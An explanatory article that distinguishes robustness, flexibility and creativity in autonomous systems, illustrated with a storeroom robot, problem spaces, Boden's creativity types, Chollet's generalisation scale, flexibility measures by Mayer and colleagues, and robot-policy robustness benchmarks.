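# Creativity, flexibility and robustness in autonomous systems: how they differ and how to test for them

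## Three ways to cope with an unforeseen situation

Robustness, flexibility and creativity are three abilities that can keep an autonomous system useful when it meets something its designers did not plan for. An autonomous system is a robot or program that senses, decides and acts without a person directing each step, such as a warehouse robot or a language model that operates a computer through a long series of commands. Engineers and biologists have studied robustness and flexibility for decades. Creativity came into the discussion from psychology and philosophy, and people agree about it much less. The three words overlap in ordinary speech, and researchers also use them inconsistently, so it helps to start with a simple case that shows the differences.

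### A box, a ball and a tray

Imagine a robot with wheels, an arm and a two-fingered gripper. Its job is to fetch a cardboard box from one side of a storeroom and put it on a bench at the other side, and it has done this several hundred times.

One morning the floor is wet, so the robot's wheels slip and it drifts off its planned path. Its controller (the program that turns a plan into motor commands) compares the robot's position with the planned one and steers to correct the difference, as it does on a dry floor when a wheel runs over a cable. The box arrives a little late. The wet floor is a perturbation, a change in the system or its surroundings that could disturb its performance. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance despite perturbations, and here the robot needs only its everyday behavior to do so.

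On another morning, the robot finds a ball where the box should be. Its usual grasp is made for two flat sides, so the ball slips out. But the robot once learned, for a different job, to lower its gripper over a melon and close its fingers below the widest point. It switches to that grasp and carries the ball across. This is flexibility, which *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (Mayer, Dal Piccol Sotto and Garcke, 2022) defines as coping with a diversity of tasks and moving easily from one task to a related one.

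Then the box falls into a narrow gap behind a shelf. The gripper does not fit into the gap, and no sequence of the robot's grasps, pushes and turns gets the box out. There is a metal tray on the bench. The robot has carried trays as cargo but has never used one as a tool. It slides the tray into the gap, works the edge under the box, tilts it and draws the box out. Of the three episodes, this one has the strongest claim to being called creative.

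Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's notion of a problem space, which they introduced to analyse how people solve problems, helps to show how using the tray differs from the other two responses. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning as creative problem solving* (Colin, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2016) describes a problem space as a set *U* of states, a starting state *u*₀ in *U*, a set *G* of goal states (also in *U*) and a set *Q* of operators, the actions that turn one state into another. Solving the problem means finding a chain of operators from *Q* that leads from *u*₀ into *G*. On the wet floor, the robot's usual chain still works. With the ball, it needs a different chain of operators already in *Q*. With the box in the gap, no chain works, however long the robot searches, until *Q* gains an operator such as "scoop with the tray".

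Colin and colleagues point to the same pattern in Wolfgang Köhler's experiments with chimpanzees. The animals could not reach some bananas until they realised that they could break branches off a tree in their enclosure and use them as sticks. The hard part was recognising a branch as a possible stick, and after that the problem was trivial.

Situations like these are rare on an assembly line, where the designer knows every object in advance, but common in an open environment, where objects and events the designer did not anticipate can appear. In *Creativity* (2016), Doncieux gives this openness as a main reason robots remain much rarer in everyday surroundings than in closed environments.

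### What "creative" means

Researchers have proposed more than a hundred definitions of creativity, but one is so widely used that it is called the standard definition. As Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger summarised it in 2012, creativity requires originality and effectiveness. Other authors write "novelty" instead of originality, and "value", "usefulness" or "appropriateness" instead of effectiveness. Both criteria are needed. If originality were enough, a robot that waved its arm about at random would be highly creative, since it would hardly ever repeat a movement, and if effectiveness were enough, so would a robot that had delivered hundreds of boxes in the same way.

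In *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*, Colin (2017) points out that something is original only in comparison with some history or group, which he calls the context, and effective only by some goal or standard, which he calls the norm. Betty, a New Caledonian crow, built a tool that got her food, though she had never made such a tool or seen another crow make one. Van Gogh's creativity rests on a comparison with the history of art and on the standards of today's critics. Both count as creative under the standard definition, but relative to different contexts and norms, so Colin advises saying which ones are meant. The tray example easily meets the definition if the context is the robot's own past and the norm is getting the box out. It may not if the norm also includes leaving the tray clean enough to serve food on.

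Scholars disagree about whether originality and effectiveness are enough for creativity. *Creativity in AI*, a survey of the field by Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues (2024), adds surprise as a further condition. It also reports the philosopher Berys Gaut's argument that a creator must be an agent, since movements of the earth's crust produce new and valuable diamonds but nobody calls the crust creative. Others would drop the condition that the result be valuable. The survey also describes psychologists' creativity tests, in which "flexibility" is a score for how many different categories a person's answers fall into. This is different from the flexibility that let the robot change its grasp.

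The word "new" is ambiguous, and the standard remedy is a distinction described in Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009). An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the individual who has it, and H-creative (H for historical) if nobody has had it before. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, but not the other way round. *Creativity in a Nutshell* gives the example of a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep with someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her remark is not H-creative, because Shakespeare made the comparison first, but it took real imagination unless somebody had coached her. Boden's example of H-creativity by a machine is a program that designed a three-dimensional silicon chip some decades ago and earned a patent for it, which requires an invention not obvious to a skilled person. The robot's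 scoop is P-creative at best, because people have long used trays to get things out of gaps.

Boden also distinguishes creative ideas by how they come about. Combinational creativity connects familiar ideas for the first time, either for that person or for anyone, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within the rules of an accepted style of thinking. Boden compares it to leaving the motorway for a small road that was already on the map. A street artist is exploring in this sense when she discovers that her usual way of sketching can also capture the hint of a smile. Most professional artists and scientists work this way most of the time.

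Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, making previously impossible ideas possible. Boden's example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé. As long as chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, they could not find the structure of benzene by searching among strings, because benzene is a ring. Kekulé changed the constraint from an open curve to a closed curve, which gave other chemists the whole of aromatic chemistry to explore.

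In the vocabulary of problem spaces, exploration finds new things inside a given space and transformation changes the space. Boden concedes that the line between them is not sharp. Any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that the old rules excluded, so somebody has to judge whether a change is fundamental or only a tweak. In the tray example, the classification depends on details of the robot's planner that an onlooker cannot see by watching the rescue. If the planner already contains a general action, "push any rigid object under any other", and the robot has simply never needed to apply it to a tray and a box, the rescue is exploration. If the planner lists trays only as things to be carried, the robot had to change its problem space first, which is transformation. One could also call the rescue combinational, since it puts together a familiar object and a familiar movement.

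### Why a good score does not settle the matter

Suppose the robot delivers 99 boxes out of 100 on a dry floor. That figure is its performance, the measured score on one task under stated conditions. A buyer will usually care more about its competence, meaning the range of tasks it can do and how well it does them. A performance score is one sample of competence. A machine that replays recorded movements might score 99, and so might one with a good feedback controller, one with twenty alternative grasps, or one that could work out what a tray can be used for. All four could get the same score because delivering boxes on a dry floor doesn't require the additional abilities.

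Doncieux argues that a real robot's behaviour in known situations does not systematically predict its behaviour in new ones, even when the two look alike to a person. A robot built to handle boxes may fail with balls of the same size, and a change in the light can cause errors in a perception system that worked well an hour before. For this reason, he wants evaluation criteria based on creativity.

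Skill at one task can easily mislead people about a machine's general ability, because inferring general ability from skill works tolerably well for humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have acquired the skill through some general ability to learn, which we can expect to show up elsewhere. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that this inference fails for machines, because a developer can achieve almost any level of skill at a given task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Adding more tasks to the test does not solve this if the developers know the tasks beforehand, since they can prepare the system for each one. Chollet therefore distinguishes situations that are new to the system from situations that are new to both the system and its developer. If a robot scoops with a tray for the first time by running a tray-scooping routine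 that a programmer wrote last year, the situation is new only to the robot, because the programmer anticipated it.

The labels also matter to people who build such systems, because each kind of failure needs a different repair. If the robot fails on the wet floor, better sensing or a faster correction loop may be enough. If it fails with the ball, it needs more grasps or a better way of choosing among those it has. These measures are unlikely to help with the box in the gap. There the robot needs a way to add to its own list of actions and, preferably, to check an addition before acting on it. *Human-Robot Co-Creativity*, a paper on robots that learn tasks from human teachers, places such problems on a spectrum by how closely the new environment resembles the one where the robot learned the task. It argues that when the two differ enough, the robot cannot carry the task over without creativity.

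### Two difficulties with the labels

Most real cases are harder to classify than the storeroom example, partly because the same behaviour can be labelled differently at different levels of description. If the robot's job is to "move the object", then the ball is a perturbation and a robot that delivers it anyway is robust, but if moving boxes and moving balls are two jobs, the same change of grasp is flexibility. Factory engineers have long faced this ambiguity. They call the number of routes through a plant that end in the same product "routing flexibility", though Mayer and colleagues observe that this notion concerns robustness rather than variety of tasks.

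Recent work with real robots shows that the border between flexibility and creativity moves in the same way. In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*, Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) had robots scoop sweets from a bowl, pull an object closer and retrieve something out of reach, using objects made for other purposes. Their method starts from a tool the robot can already use. A vision-language model (a model trained on images and text) suggests which features of that tool might matter, such as the length of a stick or the angle of its tip. A shape editor then changes one feature of the tool at a time, and the robot tries the variants in simulation to find which changes make the task fail. Finally, the robot looks for an available object whose relevant features fall within the range that worked, and transfers the grip and the point of contact from the old tool to the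 new one.

Akbulut and colleagues define creative tool use as using a tool beyond its intended purpose, and their robots meet that definition. But the robot must already have the skill with another tool. Its action is new when described object by object, because it has never done this with that object. The same action can also be described as applying an old skill to a new object, which we could just as well call "flexible".

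*VLMgineer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses tasks that lie outside the robot's capabilities. A vision-language model proposes both a tool and a way of moving it, and an evolutionary search in simulation improves the two together. Compared with what the robot could do before, the result resembles the tray, but for the whole system of model, simulator and search, inventing tools is the routine job its designers built it to do. Neither description is wrong, so we learn little from a claim that a system was creative unless its author specifies which states and actions the system already had and where the system ends.

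Whether a robot counts as creative can also depend on whether we judge its outward behaviour or the process behind it. *Human-Robot Co-Creativity* calls a robot creative if its behaviour is new for the robot or comes from a creative reasoning process. A robot that knocks the tray under the box by accident, and then happens to reverse, meets only the first condition. Colin and colleagues would not call that robot creative, nor a machine that found the tray by computing every possibility at great speed.

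The other difficulty is that a creative solution to a given problem is new only the first time. *Creative cognition*, a research agenda for psychologists, includes this in its version of the standard definition, which describes ideas as original and useful "in a specific context at a given time". When the box falls into the gap again the next day, the robot already has scooping in its repertoire, so fetching the tray now counts as flexibility, and a week later it may be routine.

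Repeated trials are better suited to measuring robustness than creativity. To measure how robust the robot is, a tester can wet the floor fifty times and average the results. If the robot rescues the same box fifty times, however, at most the first rescue is creative, and the rest are repetitions. The tester can erase the robot's memory before each trial so that the tray is always new to it, but the developers will have seen the earlier trials and may have adjusted the next version accordingly. Using a new problem for every trial avoids this, but then the tester has to show that the problems were equally hard.

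## Robustness and flexibility: definitions, measures and conflicts

### Scores for robustness

A system is robust to a stated set of perturbations if it keeps its performance on a task under them. The set has to be stated because a robot that copes well with a wet floor may still fail in dim light. To measure robustness, a tester runs the system under each perturbation and combines the results into a score.

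*AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives formulas for two ways of combining them. Suppose there are *N* tasks and *M* perturbations, and let *s*(*i*, *m*) be 1 if the system succeeds at task *i* under perturbation *m*, and 0 if it fails. Then

average success = (1/*NM*) × the sum of *s*(*i*, *m*) over all tasks and perturbations

worst-case success = (1/*N*) × the sum, over all tasks, of the smallest *s*(*i*, *m*) for that task

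In the worst-case formula, a task counts as a success only if the system completes it under every perturbation. Suppose a tester has two robots make four deliveries, each under four perturbations (a wet floor, dim light, a heavier box, a cable in the way). Robot P fails once on every delivery, each time under a different perturbation. Robot Q fails only when delivering to the top shelf, but does so under all four perturbations. Both succeed in 12 of 16 trials, so their average success is 75%, but their worst-case success is 0% for P and 75% for Q. The owner can rely on Q for everything except the top shelf, whereas P may fail on any of the four deliveries.

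The average suits perturbations that occur by chance, provided the list reflects how often each one occurs. The worst case matters more if a single failure has serious consequences, or if someone chooses the perturbation on purpose, since an attacker needs only one input that works. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats resistance to engineered attacks as a separate kind of robustness.

Worst-case scores from a short list of perturbations and a long one are not comparable, because adding a perturbation can lower the score but never raise it. Chance also lowers these scores. A robot that succeeds nine times in ten under each of 22 perturbations, with failures occurring at random, would succeed under all 22 on only about a tenth of the tasks (0.9²² ≈ 0.10). Repeating each trial and taking the lowest success rate, instead of the lowest single result, reduces this effect.

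Neither formula measures how well the system performs when nothing disturbs it. For example, suppose controller A for the storeroom robot delivers 95% of the boxes on a dry floor and 60% on a wet one, while controller B delivers 85% and 80%. Dividing the disturbed score by the normal score gives a robustness ratio of 60/95 = 0.63 for A and 80/85 = 0.94 for B. B is more robust, but which controller delivers more boxes overall depends on how often the floor is wet. If it is wet on a fraction *p* of days, A delivers 95 − 35*p* percent of boxes on average and B delivers 85 − 5*p* percent. These are equal at *p* = 1/3, so A delivers more if the floor is wet less than one day in three.

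In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) computed this ratio for seven robot policies, which are trained models that take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. They ran each policy on 40 simulated tasks, undisturbed and then under 22 perturbations, including camera blur, distracting content in the instructions, noise in the arm's reported position and delayed commands. They tested each perturbation at three strengths with five random seeds, for a total of 13,200 disturbed runs per policy. Four of the policies appear below, under the two invented controllers.

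| System | Undisturbed (%) | Disturbed (%) | Points lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 95 | 60 | 35 | 0.63 |
| Controller B | 85 | 80 | 5 | 0.94 |
| CogACT | 94.00 | 58.33 | 35.67 | 0.62 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.00 | 49.67 | 45.33 | 0.52 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.50 | 48.64 | 43.86 | 0.53 |
| UniVLA | 79.00 | 39.68 | 39.32 | 0.50 |

CogACT and AVA-VLA have almost the same success rate on the undisturbed tasks, but CogACT keeps a much larger share of its success under perturbation. UniVLA loses fewer percentage points than OpenVLA-OFT but keeps a smaller share of its success, because its undisturbed success rate is lower. The ranking of these two models therefore depends on whether one uses the difference between undisturbed and perturbed success rates or their ratio. A ratio can also make a poor system look good. For example, a robot that delivers only 10 of 100 boxes in both wet and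 dry conditions has a perfect ratio of 1. For this reason, Chen and colleagues report both success rates beside the ratio.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the same ratio for language-model agents but cap it at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing better when disturbed. They calculate it separately for faults (a tool times out), changes in the environment (a database returns its columns in another order) and rewording (a user writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription"). They regard robustness as independent of raw capability, because a weak system can perform consistently within its limits and a strong one can be erratic. Across 15 models, they found that reliability, in which they include robustness, had improved much less than accuracy.

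An overall ratio hides large differences between perturbations. OpenVLA-OFT kept about half of its success rate across all perturbations, but only 0.4% of it when the instruction contained distracting content. UniVLA kept 2.3% under motion blur. The strength of the perturbation also matters. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its success rate under mild motion blur, 28.6% under medium blur and 2.2% under strong blur, whereas TBD-VLA, another of the seven policies, stayed near 68% at all three strengths.

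Similar-sounding perturbations can give opposite results. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, noise in the reported pose of the robot's hand was among the most damaging perturbations, and the policies kept only 39% of their success on average. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that disturbs the hardware set-up, found no loss from noise in the reported arm pose, while moving the main camera to a new mount cut success nearly in half. The two benchmarks tested different groups of policies, and the noise may have differed in strength. A claim that a robot "is robust to sensor noise" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the type and amount of noise.

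Results on at least one such list show signs of progress. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that policies' success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, especially in the camera's viewpoint and the arm's starting pose. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that scored 96.75% on the standard tasks and 80.03% on the 10,030 disturbed variants in LIBERO-Plus, a ratio of 0.83, without additional training. The policy was still weakest on the same two kinds of change, scoring 60.77% with new starting poses and 65.67% with new viewpoints.

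### Absorbing a disturbance or adapting to it

These scores measure how much performance a system keeps but not how it keeps it. Mayer and colleagues distinguish between absorbing a disturbance without changing configuration and changing configuration to suit the new situation. A configuration is the current setting of everything adjustable in the system, such as the parameters of a controller, the weights of a neural network or the genes that are active in a cell.

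The storeroom robot copes with the wet floor without adapting, since its controller keeps the parameters it uses on a dry one. If the robot detected the slipping and switched to a lower speed limit, it would be adapting.

*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) shows how a designer can build absorption into a robot policy. In a coordinate system fixed to the room, the commands for reaching the same cup can have very different values when the arm starts from another pose. The method expresses movements in a local coordinate system that depends on what the policy observes, which removes part of this difference before the policy computes a command. As expected from this explanation, the largest gains came when the viewpoint or starting pose changed, though success rates in those cases still reached only 69.7% and 66.0%, respectively.

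Large disturbances often call for adaptation. A robot with a broken finger may be able to push the boxes it can no longer grip, whereas steering more firmly would not make up for the damage. Its overall job is still to deliver boxes, but the lower-level task changes from gripping to pushing. Flexibility in the lower-level task is thus a way to achieve robustness in the overall job. Similarly, a six-legged robot can find a new gait after damage to a leg. According to Mayer and colleagues, both parts of flexibility contribute to robustness, because a system that adapts easily restores its function quickly, and one that can do many different tasks can cope with more kinds of disturbance.

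Some engineers reserve the word "robust" for the first route. *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy* (Alexis, 2020) uses "resilience" for the overall ability, which it divides into robustness (absorbing and withstanding disturbances), redundancy (spare capacity and back-up systems) and resourcefulness (adapting and responding flexibly). By these definitions, the robot that pushes boxes with a broken finger is resilient because it is resourceful. The definitions matter when comparing test results, because a "robustness" test that allows no time for adaptation measures only absorption.

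The length of a test can change which robot looks more robust. Suppose two robots each break a finger. The first delivers 80% of its boxes from then on. The second fails its first ten deliveries while it learns to push, then succeeds 95% of the time. Over 20 deliveries the second robot averages 47.5% and looks fragile, but over 200 it averages about 90% and beats the first. Tests that introduce a novelty partway through a task can record both the drop in performance and the recovery. The runs in *LIBERO-MOR* last at most 220 steps and the policies have fixed configurations, so its ratios mostly measure absorption.

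Designers can also remove the need for either route by changing the environment. Mayer and colleagues quote Herbert Simon's remark that mechanisation has more often replaced "rough terrain with a smooth environment" than imitated human flexibility. Drying the storeroom floor is a modest example. The extreme example is the assembly line, which makes a few very similar things efficiently. A job shop has groups of general-purpose machines, and workpieces take different paths between them. It can make many different things but is less efficient and needs costly machinery.

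### What it costs to change tasks

The first half of Mayer and colleagues' definition of flexibility is moving easily from one task to a related one. They measure this by the time, energy or number of operations the move takes, with a minus sign in front so that a more flexible system scores higher. The measures always refer to a task context, which is a set of tasks together with the probability of meeting each one, so flexibility, like robustness, is relative to a list.

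The simplest case is a system that already knows a suitable configuration for every task. Only the cost of switching matters then, and the average-case measure, called reconfigurability, is

ρ(*S*) = −E[*c*(*T*₁, *T*₂)]

Here *T*₁ and *T*₂ are two tasks picked independently at random from the context, *c*(*T*₁, *T*₂) is the lowest cost at which system *S* can switch from a configuration that suits *T*₁ to one that suits *T*₂, and E is the average. A more cautious version uses the highest cost for any pair of tasks instead of the average. Suppose nine deliveries in ten are boxes, one in ten is a ball, and changing grippers takes 300 seconds. Two random deliveries differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the average is 54 seconds, while the worst case is 300 seconds.

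If the system first has to find out how to do the new task, search and learning add to the cost. The measure is then adaptability:

α(*S*) = −E[*c*(*H*ₙ, *T*)]

*H*ₙ is a history of *n* tasks the system has already performed, *T* is the new task, and the cost now includes finding a suitable configuration as well as switching to it. The history helps if it has given the system a good starting point for the search or a better way of searching. But it can make the search worse than a random one if the new task is unrelated to the old ones. Mayer and colleagues expect the search cost to shrink to zero for a powerful enough learner with a long enough history. Adaptability then rises towards its upper limit, reconfigurability.

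They set the cost to infinity when no suitable configuration exists or the system cannot find one. In open environments, this can give good and bad systems the same score. If one delivery in a thousand is impossible for a robot, as the box in the gap was before the robot could scoop with a tray, its average cost is infinite, and so is that of a much worse robot that fails half of its deliveries. One remedy is to cap the cost of a failure. Another is to average only over the tasks the robot can do and report the number of impossible ones separately.

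The second half of the definition, coping with diverse tasks, needs a different measure. Mayer and colleagues give the system a random sequence of tasks and add up what it spends on adapting to each one and on carrying it out:

total cost of *n* tasks = the sum, for *i* = 1 to *n*, of [*c*(*H*ᵢ₋₁, *T*ᵢ) + the cost of running *T*ᵢ]

Task richness is the average number of tasks the system can complete while this total stays below a budget *b*:

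Δ(*S*) = E[the largest *n* for which the total cost of *n* tasks is less than *b*]

The time budget can change the ranking. Suppose robot X needs 4 hours to learn each new task. Robot Y needs 12 hours for its first task but only 2 for each later one, because it learns something general from the first. Both take an hour to carry out each task once they have learned it. With a budget of 21 hours, X completes four tasks and Y three. With 41 hours, X completes eight and Y ten. Mayer and colleagues therefore compare designs by how fast the number of completed tasks grows as the budget increases.

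Task richness treats all tasks as equally different, so that fetching a red box and then a blue one counts as much as fetching a box and then watering a plant. To correct this, Mayer and colleagues define task diversity, which replaces the number of tasks by

ℓ(*H*ₙ) = 1 + *d*(*T*₁, *T*₂) + *d*(*T*₂, *T*₃) + … + *d*(*T*ₙ₋₁, *T*ₙ)

where *d* is a distance between two tasks. The measure then takes the largest ℓ that fits into the budget, again on average. Because it adds up the distances between neighbours in the sequence, a robot that alternates between a box and a ball gains the same distance at every change, although it never does a third task. It is also hard to say what *d* should be. Mayer and colleagues argue that how closely two tasks are related depends in the end on how similar their solutions are, which nobody can know with certainty beforehand. Experts can estimate the distances,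 but their estimates may be wrong.

A system that can adapt does not always benefit from doing so. For example, a general-purpose grasp that works for both boxes and balls might take 30 seconds per object, while a specialised grasp takes 20 seconds but requires a minute to set up. Switching to the specialised grasp saves time only for batches of more than six objects. Mayer and colleagues treat such cases as specialisation on the fly and distinguish them from cases where each task strictly requires its own configuration.

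### The logic-circuit experiment

Mayer and colleagues demonstrate their measures on a simulation that Parter, Kashtan and Alon published in 2008. It simulates electronic circuits with four inputs, twelve gates and one output. Every gate computes NAND, so it outputs 0 if both of its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. NAND is useful for such experiments because one can build any function of true-or-false inputs from it. A circuit's configuration is a string of 100 bits that specifies how its gates connect.

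A genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, keeps a population of 5,000 such strings. It scores each circuit by the share of the 16 possible inputs that produce the right output, then breeds the next generation from the better circuits, with random changes.

All the training targets have the form *f*(*g*(*x*₁, *x*₂), *h*(*x*₃, *x*₄)). The functions *g* and *h* each check whether two inputs are equal or whether they differ, and *f* joins the two answers with AND or OR. For example, a target could be "the first two inputs are equal and the last two differ". One population evolved towards a single target. For another, the target could switch at random among three such targets every 20 generations. The experimenters then tested both populations on twenty new targets in which *f*, *g* or *h* was a function that had not occurred in training.

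The adaptation cost is the number of generations a population needs to reach a set level of success on a new target. The population with varying targets needed 3, and the one with a fixed target needed more than 10. The reconfiguration cost is the number of bits that change between the old circuit and the new one. With varying targets, it was on average a fifth as large as with a fixed target. Mayer and colleagues describe the circuits evolved with varying targets as "at least three times more adaptable". Adaptability is negative in their system, so the factor of three makes sense only for the costs.

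Both populations had the same number of gates, the same encoding and the same search algorithm, so the difference came entirely from their histories. The changing targets had favoured circuits whose wiring matched the structure of the problem, with separate parts for *g*, *h* and *f*. Evolution can replace AND with OR in such a circuit by altering only the part that joins the two answers, and the rest keeps working. Someone who knew only the gates and the search algorithm could not have told which population was more flexible.

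The circuits that had evolved under varying targets adapted easily only to new targets that shared the same structure as the earlier ones. A test using only such targets would have overstated how flexible the circuits were in general.

Systems can also become modular when their tasks do not change. In a 2013 experiment that Mayer and colleagues also report, Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved neural networks to detect objects on the left and right sides of an artificial retina. The networks became more modular when they were rewarded for having fewer and shorter connections as well as for performance. After the task changed between "an object on the left or the right" and "an object on the left and the right", these networks adapted in 12 generations, compared with 222 for networks rewarded only for performance.

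### One scale of generalisation

Chollet puts robustness and flexibility on a single scale of how far a system can go beyond the situations it has met before. His lowest level is for systems that face no uncertainty, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game. Such a program may never lose, but it does not generalise, because its creator could have known every position in advance.

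The next level is local generalisation, which Chollet equates with robustness and describes as adaptation to "known unknowns". A system at this level handles new examples from a known range, within one task or a well-defined set of tasks, after seeing plenty of examples from that range. For instance, an image classifier is robust in this sense if it correctly sorts new pictures of cats and dogs after training on many labelled ones.

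Broad generalisation, which he equates with flexibility, means handling a broad category of tasks and environments without further human help, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. His example is a domestic robot that can enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

Chollet places two levels above flexibility, extreme generalisation and universality. Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met. In 2019, he knew of only biological examples, namely humans and possibly other intelligent species. He calls it "generality" when it covers the range of tasks within human experience. Universality would extend generality to any task that could practically be tackled in our universe, and he does not consider it a reasonable goal for AI.

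Chollet defines flexibility and robustness differently from Mayer and colleagues. A factory machine with fifty programmed set-ups may be highly flexible for Mayer and colleagues, because it changes tasks easily, but it is not flexible for Chollet if its engineers listed all fifty in advance. A delivery robot that learns to push boxes after a kind of damage nobody anticipated is robust at the level of its job for Mayer and colleagues, but Chollet's definition of robustness covers only disturbances of an anticipated kind. Placing flexibility above robustness on a single scale also suggests that a flexible system must already be robust. This need not be true if we measure flexibility by how easily a system changes tasks, since a robot may learn new deliveries quickly and still do all of them badly on a wet floor.

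Chollet's definition of flexibility also covers some behaviour that other authors would call creative. The box in the gap is an unforeseen problem within a familiar kind of work, so a robot that regularly solved such problems would show broad generalisation, whether it already had the action it needed or had to add it. Chollet's scale depends on how unfamiliar the situation is, while the problem-space distinction between flexibility and creativity depends on what has to change in the system.

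### Flexible means and expanding goals

The same overlap appears in biology. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) start from a definition of intelligence that they attribute to William James, "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". Their example is getting a drink of water. A person can open a refrigerator, ask a waiter or drink from a river, and someone thirsty and stranded on a desert island may light a fire to attract a passing ship. All of these count as flexible problem-solving, but Pezzulo and Levin describe solutions like the fire as novel or creative.

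Pezzulo and Levin distinguish flexibility from scalability, which is the capacity to face entirely new problems and pursue entirely new goals. A bacterium tracks the sugar concentration around it, while a human can buy sugar to bake a cake or work towards stable food prices in the next century. The human has more ways of getting sugar, but also has goals much further away in space and time. Pezzulo and Levin call the reach of an agent's goals, memory and predictions its "cognitive light cone", and scalability is the ability to widen it.

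A system can therefore be very flexible without being scalable. If the storeroom robot found twenty ingenious ways to retrieve fallen boxes, its only goal would still be to deliver them. It would begin to scale if it also investigated why boxes fall behind the shelf and set itself the goal of closing the gap.

The boundary between flexibility and scalability is not always clear. At one point, Pezzulo and Levin define flexibility as devising new solutions "within familiar contexts", but a desert island is an unfamiliar context for most people. Their account is consistent if "familiar" refers to the goal, since quenching thirst is a familiar goal anywhere. On that reading, inventing a new means counts as flexibility however surprising it is, and only new problems and goals require scalability. Researchers who define creativity by a change in the problem space would instead ask whether lighting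 a fire was already among the actions the castaway could consider, regardless of whether the goal is new. Pezzulo and Levin also connect their distinction with definitions of creativity, but they include finding new problems and goals on the creative side, as well as finding new ways to solve them.

One of their biological cases involves robustness, flexibility and creativity at once. When researchers expose planarian flatworms to barium, which blocks potassium channels in their cells, the worms quickly lose their heads. They then grow new heads that work despite the barium, with changes in the activity of only a handful of their tens of thousands of genes. At the level of having a working head, the worms are robust, and they achieve this by adapting. At the level of gene activity, they are flexible, because they have moved to another configuration. The solution also meets the standard definition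 of creativity, because it is useful and is new to the worms, which had not met this stress in their history.

### When robustness and flexibility conflict

A system can score well for robustness because it is inflexible. The robot policies in *LIBERO-Plus* were largely insensitive to changes in the wording of their instructions. Further experiments showed that they tended to ignore the instructions completely, rather than understanding that the different wordings meant the same thing. Such a policy passes any test of rewording, but users can't change its task by changing the instructions. Testers can detect this by including instructions that change the task and checking whether the behaviour changes with them.

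Mayer and colleagues describe a more general form of this tension, which arises in the search for new functions. If many configurations do the same thing, an accidental change of configuration is unlikely to affect what the system does, which is good for robustness. But a deliberate search is then also less likely to find a new function.

Some invented numbers for the 100-bit circuits illustrate this. A circuit has 100 neighbours, each made by flipping one bit of its string. Suppose 95 of them compute the same function as the original. A random flip then does harm at most 5% of the time, so the circuit is very robust, but at most five new functions are one flip away. If only 40 neighbours computed the same function, the circuit would be fragile, but up to 60 new functions would be one flip away. For a single circuit and a single flip, greater robustness therefore means fewer neighbours that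 could compute something new.

Evolution can get around this because it works with populations over many steps. The set of all configurations that perform a given task equally well is a neutral space, and a mutation between two of them is a neutral mutation. If 1,000 circuits compute the same function but have drifted apart through neutral mutations, each may still have only five neighbours that do something else, but those five may differ from circuit to circuit. Together, the circuits could have as many as 5,000 neighbours with new functions, far more than the 60 around the fragile circuit, while each remains as robust as before.

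This works only if the circuits have different neighbours. Mayer and colleagues stress the difference between redundancy, where parts do the same thing under all conditions, and degeneracy, where parts do the same thing under some conditions and different things under others. A storeroom robot with two identical grippers has redundancy. The spare helps if the first one breaks, but it does not let the robot do anything new. A robot with a gripper and a suction cup can lift a box with either, so it can also lose one and still work, and the suction cup lets it pick up a sheet of glass. According to simulations by Whitacre and Bender that Mayer and colleagues cite, degeneracy can make a system more able to evolve, but redundancy cannot. Moving further through a neutral space also does not guarantee new functions if the systems in it are merely copies of each other.

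Pezzulo and Levin describe a case from newts that seems to fit. Eight to ten cells normally form the wall of a kidney tubule. When experimenters make the cells larger by giving them extra copies of the genome, fewer cells build a tubule of the same shape, and when the cells become enormous, a single cell bends around itself to form it. Communication between cells and bending within one cell are different mechanisms, but they produce the same structure.

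A single robot cannot use the evolutionary solution directly, because it has only one configuration at a time and cannot drift through a thousand others during a delivery. But it can store a varied set of working configurations, or search such a set in simulation, much as the genetic algorithm kept 5,000 circuits at once. This takes memory and computing time, and the alternatives bring no benefit while nothing changes.

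Keeping one part of a system stable while others vary around it can also ease the conflict. Mayer and colleagues describe "bow-tie" architectures, in which many possible inputs pass through a small, unchanging core and lead to many possible outputs. In metabolism, cells convert many nutrients into a few common intermediates, from which they make sugars, amino acids and other building blocks. An organism can change its diet without changing this core, and the signals that regulate the core can evolve while the core stays the same. A robot could use the same grasping routine with different cameras and different delivery plans, as long as the routine's connections to them remained simple.

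A system can also be robust to most disturbances and very sensitive to a few. Mayer and colleagues report simulations by Bar-Yam and Epstein of 1,000-node networks in which most nodes have few connections and a few, called hubs, have very many. When nodes were changed at random, many had to change before the network moved to another state. With the right pattern of connections, changing four hubs, or even only the largest, was enough. A controller could use the hubs to change what the network does, and the network would still withstand most random errors. But a fault in the largest hub can also change the state of the whole network.

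## Creativity as a change in the problem space

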